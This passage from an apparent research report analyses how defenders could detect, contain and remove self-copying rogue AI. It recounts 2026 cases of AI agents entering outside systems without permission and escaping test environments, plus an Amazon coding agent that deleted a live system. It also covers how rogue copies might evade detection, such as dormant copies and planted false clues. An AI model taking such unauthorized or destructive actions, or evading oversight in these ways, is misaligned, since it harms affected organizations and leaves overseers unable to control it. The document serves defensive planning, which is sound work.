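| Network access | Connections to unfamiliar machines, signs of copying | Network operators and security companies | Traffic that looks like ordinary business |

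The experts had most confidence in detecting an agent by its calls to a model on someone else's servers. An agent with no powerful model of its own must send each step of its reasoning to such a model, and only a few cloud companies run the best ones. Those companies could notice an agent that belongs to no known customer. This does not work for an AI that runs entirely on computers it controls. Bollinger and colleagues rate the chance of spotting such an AI's copies as low from public data, but high for investigators with legal access to companies' records.

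They call their methods untested because nobody has confirmed a case of the kind they are looking for. They also say public information cannot reveal a loss of control in real time or with much certainty.

The closest thing to a working system is the Loss of Control Observatory, run by a British think tank, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. It collected more than 183,000 chatbot conversations that users had posted online and found 698 credible incidents related to scheming between October 2025 and March 2026. The monthly number of incidents rose almost fivefold, though some of that increase may reflect more people using AI agents and posting about them. The method also depends on users seeing misbehavior and reporting it, so it would miss a copy hiding on a hijacked server with no user.

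Bollinger and colleagues think a more urgent danger is an AI that has legitimate access to an organization's systems and goes beyond what its operators intended. In December 2025, a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business was assigned a routine bug fix. It deleted the live system to rebuild it, which caused a 13-hour outage. Defenders had no need to hunt for the agent, because it was running where its operators had put it.

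Better records of where AI chips are would help defenders find copies of a rogue that run on stolen or rented hardware. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates the tools that governments would need to stop AI development, many of which would also help find a rogue. The paper identifies no technical obstacle to tracking chip shipments or inspecting data centers. It rates two other kinds of tools as not ready: chips that report their own location, and software or hardware that checks what a chip is computing. An inspector could therefore confirm that 10,000 chips were in the right building without knowing what was running on them.

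### How long it took to notice the incidents of 2026

AI agents entered other organizations' systems without permission several times in 2026, and these cases give a rough idea of how soon somebody notices. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. McKerchar reports in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* that the models reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic then searched their older records and found more cases.

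| What happened | When | Who noticed, and how | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI agent entered four Australian government systems | June 18 | OpenAI, while reviewing earlier training and tests | About two months |
| Claude models entered the systems of three organizations | The earliest in April | Anthropic, while reviewing 141,006 test runs | About three months for the earliest |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered another outside system | January | Anthropic, while collecting transcripts for METR, a group that evaluates AI models | About seven months |

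The Australian government learned of the first case from OpenAI. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) dates the company's email to September 10, 84 days after the intrusion. OpenAI sent it to a public inbox that was checked once a day. Staff read it on September 11, alerted the national cyber agency four days later, and did not ask OpenAI for details until September 22. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation before reporting in full, but conceded that it should have shared its early findings sooner. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that the agent had opened both public and nonpublic files.

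Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed the three Claude cases on July 30, so the company's search of 141,006 runs took at most nine days from OpenAI's announcement. The long delays before that mainly show that nobody had been looking. The three cases involved six runs, or about one in 23,500, according to figures quoted by Willison (2026). At that rate, an alarm that wrongly flagged only 0.1 percent of harmless runs would have produced 141 false alarms for six real ones.

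The AI agents Anthropic used for the search also missed a set of transcripts from tests that turned out to have internet access. The January case was among them. A person or program that had listed the tests in a different way might have found that case in July.

Not every case took months. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during the institute's own testing, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access for the test.

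A real rogue would be harder to find than any of these agents. Developers and testers ran these agents and so had records of what they did, whereas an AI running on stolen computers would send no transcripts to its developer. In the Claude cases that Anthropic disclosed in July, the model had also been wrongly told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, so it had no apparent reason to hide.

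### Finding every copy, or removing copies faster than they multiply

Suppose a rogue AI has 100 hidden copies and defenders have a 99 percent chance of finding each one, independently of the others. On average they would miss one copy, and they would find all 100 only 37 percent of the time. They would have the same 37 percent chance of stopping 100 separate attacks if they had a 99 percent chance of stopping each one.

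A copy that the defenders miss can multiply again, but they can still win by repeating the search often enough. If copies double every day and each search removes 99% of them, searching every six days shrinks the population, because it grows only 64-fold between searches. When the searches are seven days apart, it grows 128-fold and the defenders slowly lose.

The same idea works for defenders who search all the time. Let *N* be the number of copies, *g* the number of new copies that each one makes per day, and *h* the share of copies that defenders remove per day. Then:

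dN/dt = (g − h)N

The number of copies shrinks whenever *h* is greater than *g*, even if every search misses some. Similarly, a measles outbreak ends if each patient infects fewer than one other person on average, even if doctors don't find every patient. The table shows how many copies would exist after 30 days, starting from 100.

| Average time before defenders remove a copy | Each copy makes a new one every 10 days | Each copy makes a new one every 5 days |
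|---|---|---|
| 2 days | Almost certainly none | Almost certainly none |
| 5 days | 5 | 100 |
| 10 days | 100 | About 2,000 |
| 20 days | About 450 | About 9,000 |

Delays in getting permission can decide whether defenders win. If defenders need three days to find a copy and can remove it at once, they easily beat a rogue that makes a new copy every ten days. If they need another nine days for permission, as at the waterworks, each copy survives for 12 days and makes 1.2 new ones, so the population grows. Instead of raising *h*, defenders can lower *g* by repairing the software flaws that let copies spread.

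Shrinking the population is enough only if a few copies can do little harm. If defenders remove copies after five days and each copy makes another every ten days, 100 copies fall to an average of one after 46 days, with a 60 percent chance that none is left. After 92 days, that chance is above 99 percent. By then, the copies have run for a combined total of about 1,000 days. If each has a one-in-10,000 chance per day of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is nearly 10 percent. If the defenders had started when there was only one copy, the risk would have been about 0.1 percent.

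The equation also assumes that defenders can reach every copy. Suppose five of the 100 copies keep multiplying in a country that refuses to cooperate. Defenders elsewhere remove nearly all of the other 95 within a month, but by then the five have become 100. Shared blind spots cause the same problem in Koopman's search formula, and it is worse here because the target multiplies.

### Hunter/killer AI

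*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, considers what the United States could do about a rogue AI that had already spread around the world and was about to cause a catastrophe. One option is "hunter/killer AI", a program that would move from machine to machine, find the rogue's copies and delete them.

The hunter would have to break into computers and stay there, defeat an opponent that adapts, and remain under human control. Vermeer assumes the hacking skills would exist, since the rogue would already have them. He doubts the hunter could both win and stay under control, because the restrictions that let people control it might make it lose to an unrestricted rogue.

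One argument in the hunter's favor is that it could use whole data centers, while the rogue would have to scrounge computing power from scattered devices and fight their defenses. This is a specific form of Barak's argument, and it works only if more computing power makes the hunter more capable. Vermeer calls the whole idea speculative.

Something similar has happened on a small scale. In August 2003, a worm called Blaster was spreading among Windows computers when an unknown programmer released a second worm, Welchia, which entered through the same flaw, deleted Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's repair. Welchia's own traffic disrupted networks, including one used by the US Navy and Marine Corps. When German police deleted the Emotet malware from infected computers in 2021, they avoided this problem by sending the update that removed it through servers they had already seized.

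Vermeer also discusses "digital vermin", programs that would spread widely and use up computing power to keep it from the rogue. They would lower *g* in the equation. A built-in off switch would let people remove them afterward, but the rogue might find and use it first.

His other, cruder options are setting off nuclear explosions high above the ground and shutting down the internet. The explosions could damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, but covering even a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 of them. Other nuclear powers would see what looked like a preemptive strike and might respond in kind. Shutting down the internet would not delete any copies of the rogue AI, and it would leave people without their usual means of organizing the hunt.

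Vermeer thinks AI tools are more likely to work than either of these, but he concludes that nothing available now is likely to be reliable. He puts more weight on preventing such a crisis and on planning for one with other countries. The unilateralist's curse makes this planning more important, since any one government could release a hunter that the others thought too dangerous.

### RAND's exercise and the problem of attribution

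Defenders first have to realize that they are fighting an AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the results of four exercises that RAND ran in 2025, with 11 to 14 people in each, to see how American leaders might respond to a rogue. The players, who included current and former officials, took the roles of the president's senior security advisers.

The game began with a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. If it was China, the players wanted to prepare for a war over Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition against them, preferably including China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. The players considered these responses incompatible, since the United States could hardly mobilize against China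 while asking for its close cooperation.

A week later in the game, the players learned that AI agents had carried out the attack and spread through computers worldwide. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by then. If the copies doubled every day, there would be 128 times as many after that week. Real investigators might not get a clear answer even after a week, particularly if the AI planted false clues like those in Olympic Destroyer.

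The players therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting essential services and isolating data centers that the attacker might have entered. They also wanted to capture and study a copy of the AI, and noted that private companies employ most of the people who could do this. They did not know which machines to switch off first or whether the government could do so.

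The exercise is evidence of what officials would want to know, but it didn't test whether a hunt would succeed. RAND wrote the scenario, so the players' pessimism partly reflects how far the AI had already spread in the story. Still, the same conflict between responses would arise in any attack where China and a rogue AI were both plausible suspects.

### Containing a rogue before removing it

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, proposes a two-stage response. Defenders first contain the AI by cutting off what it needs to operate, such as data centers, networks and electricity. They then eliminate it, keeping the restrictions in place until they have finished.

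The removal equation supports this order. If containment stops all copying, *g* is zero and even slow defenders will win. With defenders taking an average of 20 days to remove each copy, 100 copies would have grown to about 450 in a month, but without copying they would fall to an average of one in about three months. Networks would have to stay restricted for those three months, possibly across a whole country.

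Gruetzemacher matches the measures to the severity of the threat. The mildest include closer monitoring, isolating particular systems and using AI against the rogue. More severe measures shut down networks and computing centers. The most severe cut off power and industrial production, causing catastrophic damage to prevent something worse. He recommends making food, medicine and power supplies more robust in advance, partly because leaders will be more willing to order a shutdown if they know it is survivable.

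If an AI is actively resisting, he wants officials to increase the pressure step by step. Some losses of control would be accidents, such as many trading programs triggering one another. For these he prefers automatic circuit breakers like the ones that halt trading on a stock exchange. A circuit breaker does not have to wait for a committee, so it avoids much of the delay that the RAND players faced. It can also stop harmless systems by mistake, but this does less harm if people can restart them quickly.

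His framework leaves out detection and verification, which he considers crucial but outside its scope. Yet officials need both for choosing the right measures and for deciding when to lift them. Gruetzemacher warns that a contained AI may leave dormant copies on scattered devices. A dormant copy makes no new copies and leaves few traces, so it may survive a search that removes all the active ones and start multiplying once the networks reopen.

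Defenders would therefore have to reopen them without being certain that the AI was gone. Suppose they think there is an even chance that a copy remains. If a search that would find a copy 90 percent of the time finds nothing, the chance falls to 9 percent. A second search by a different method could reduce it to 1 percent if it also found nothing, but would keep the country offline for longer.
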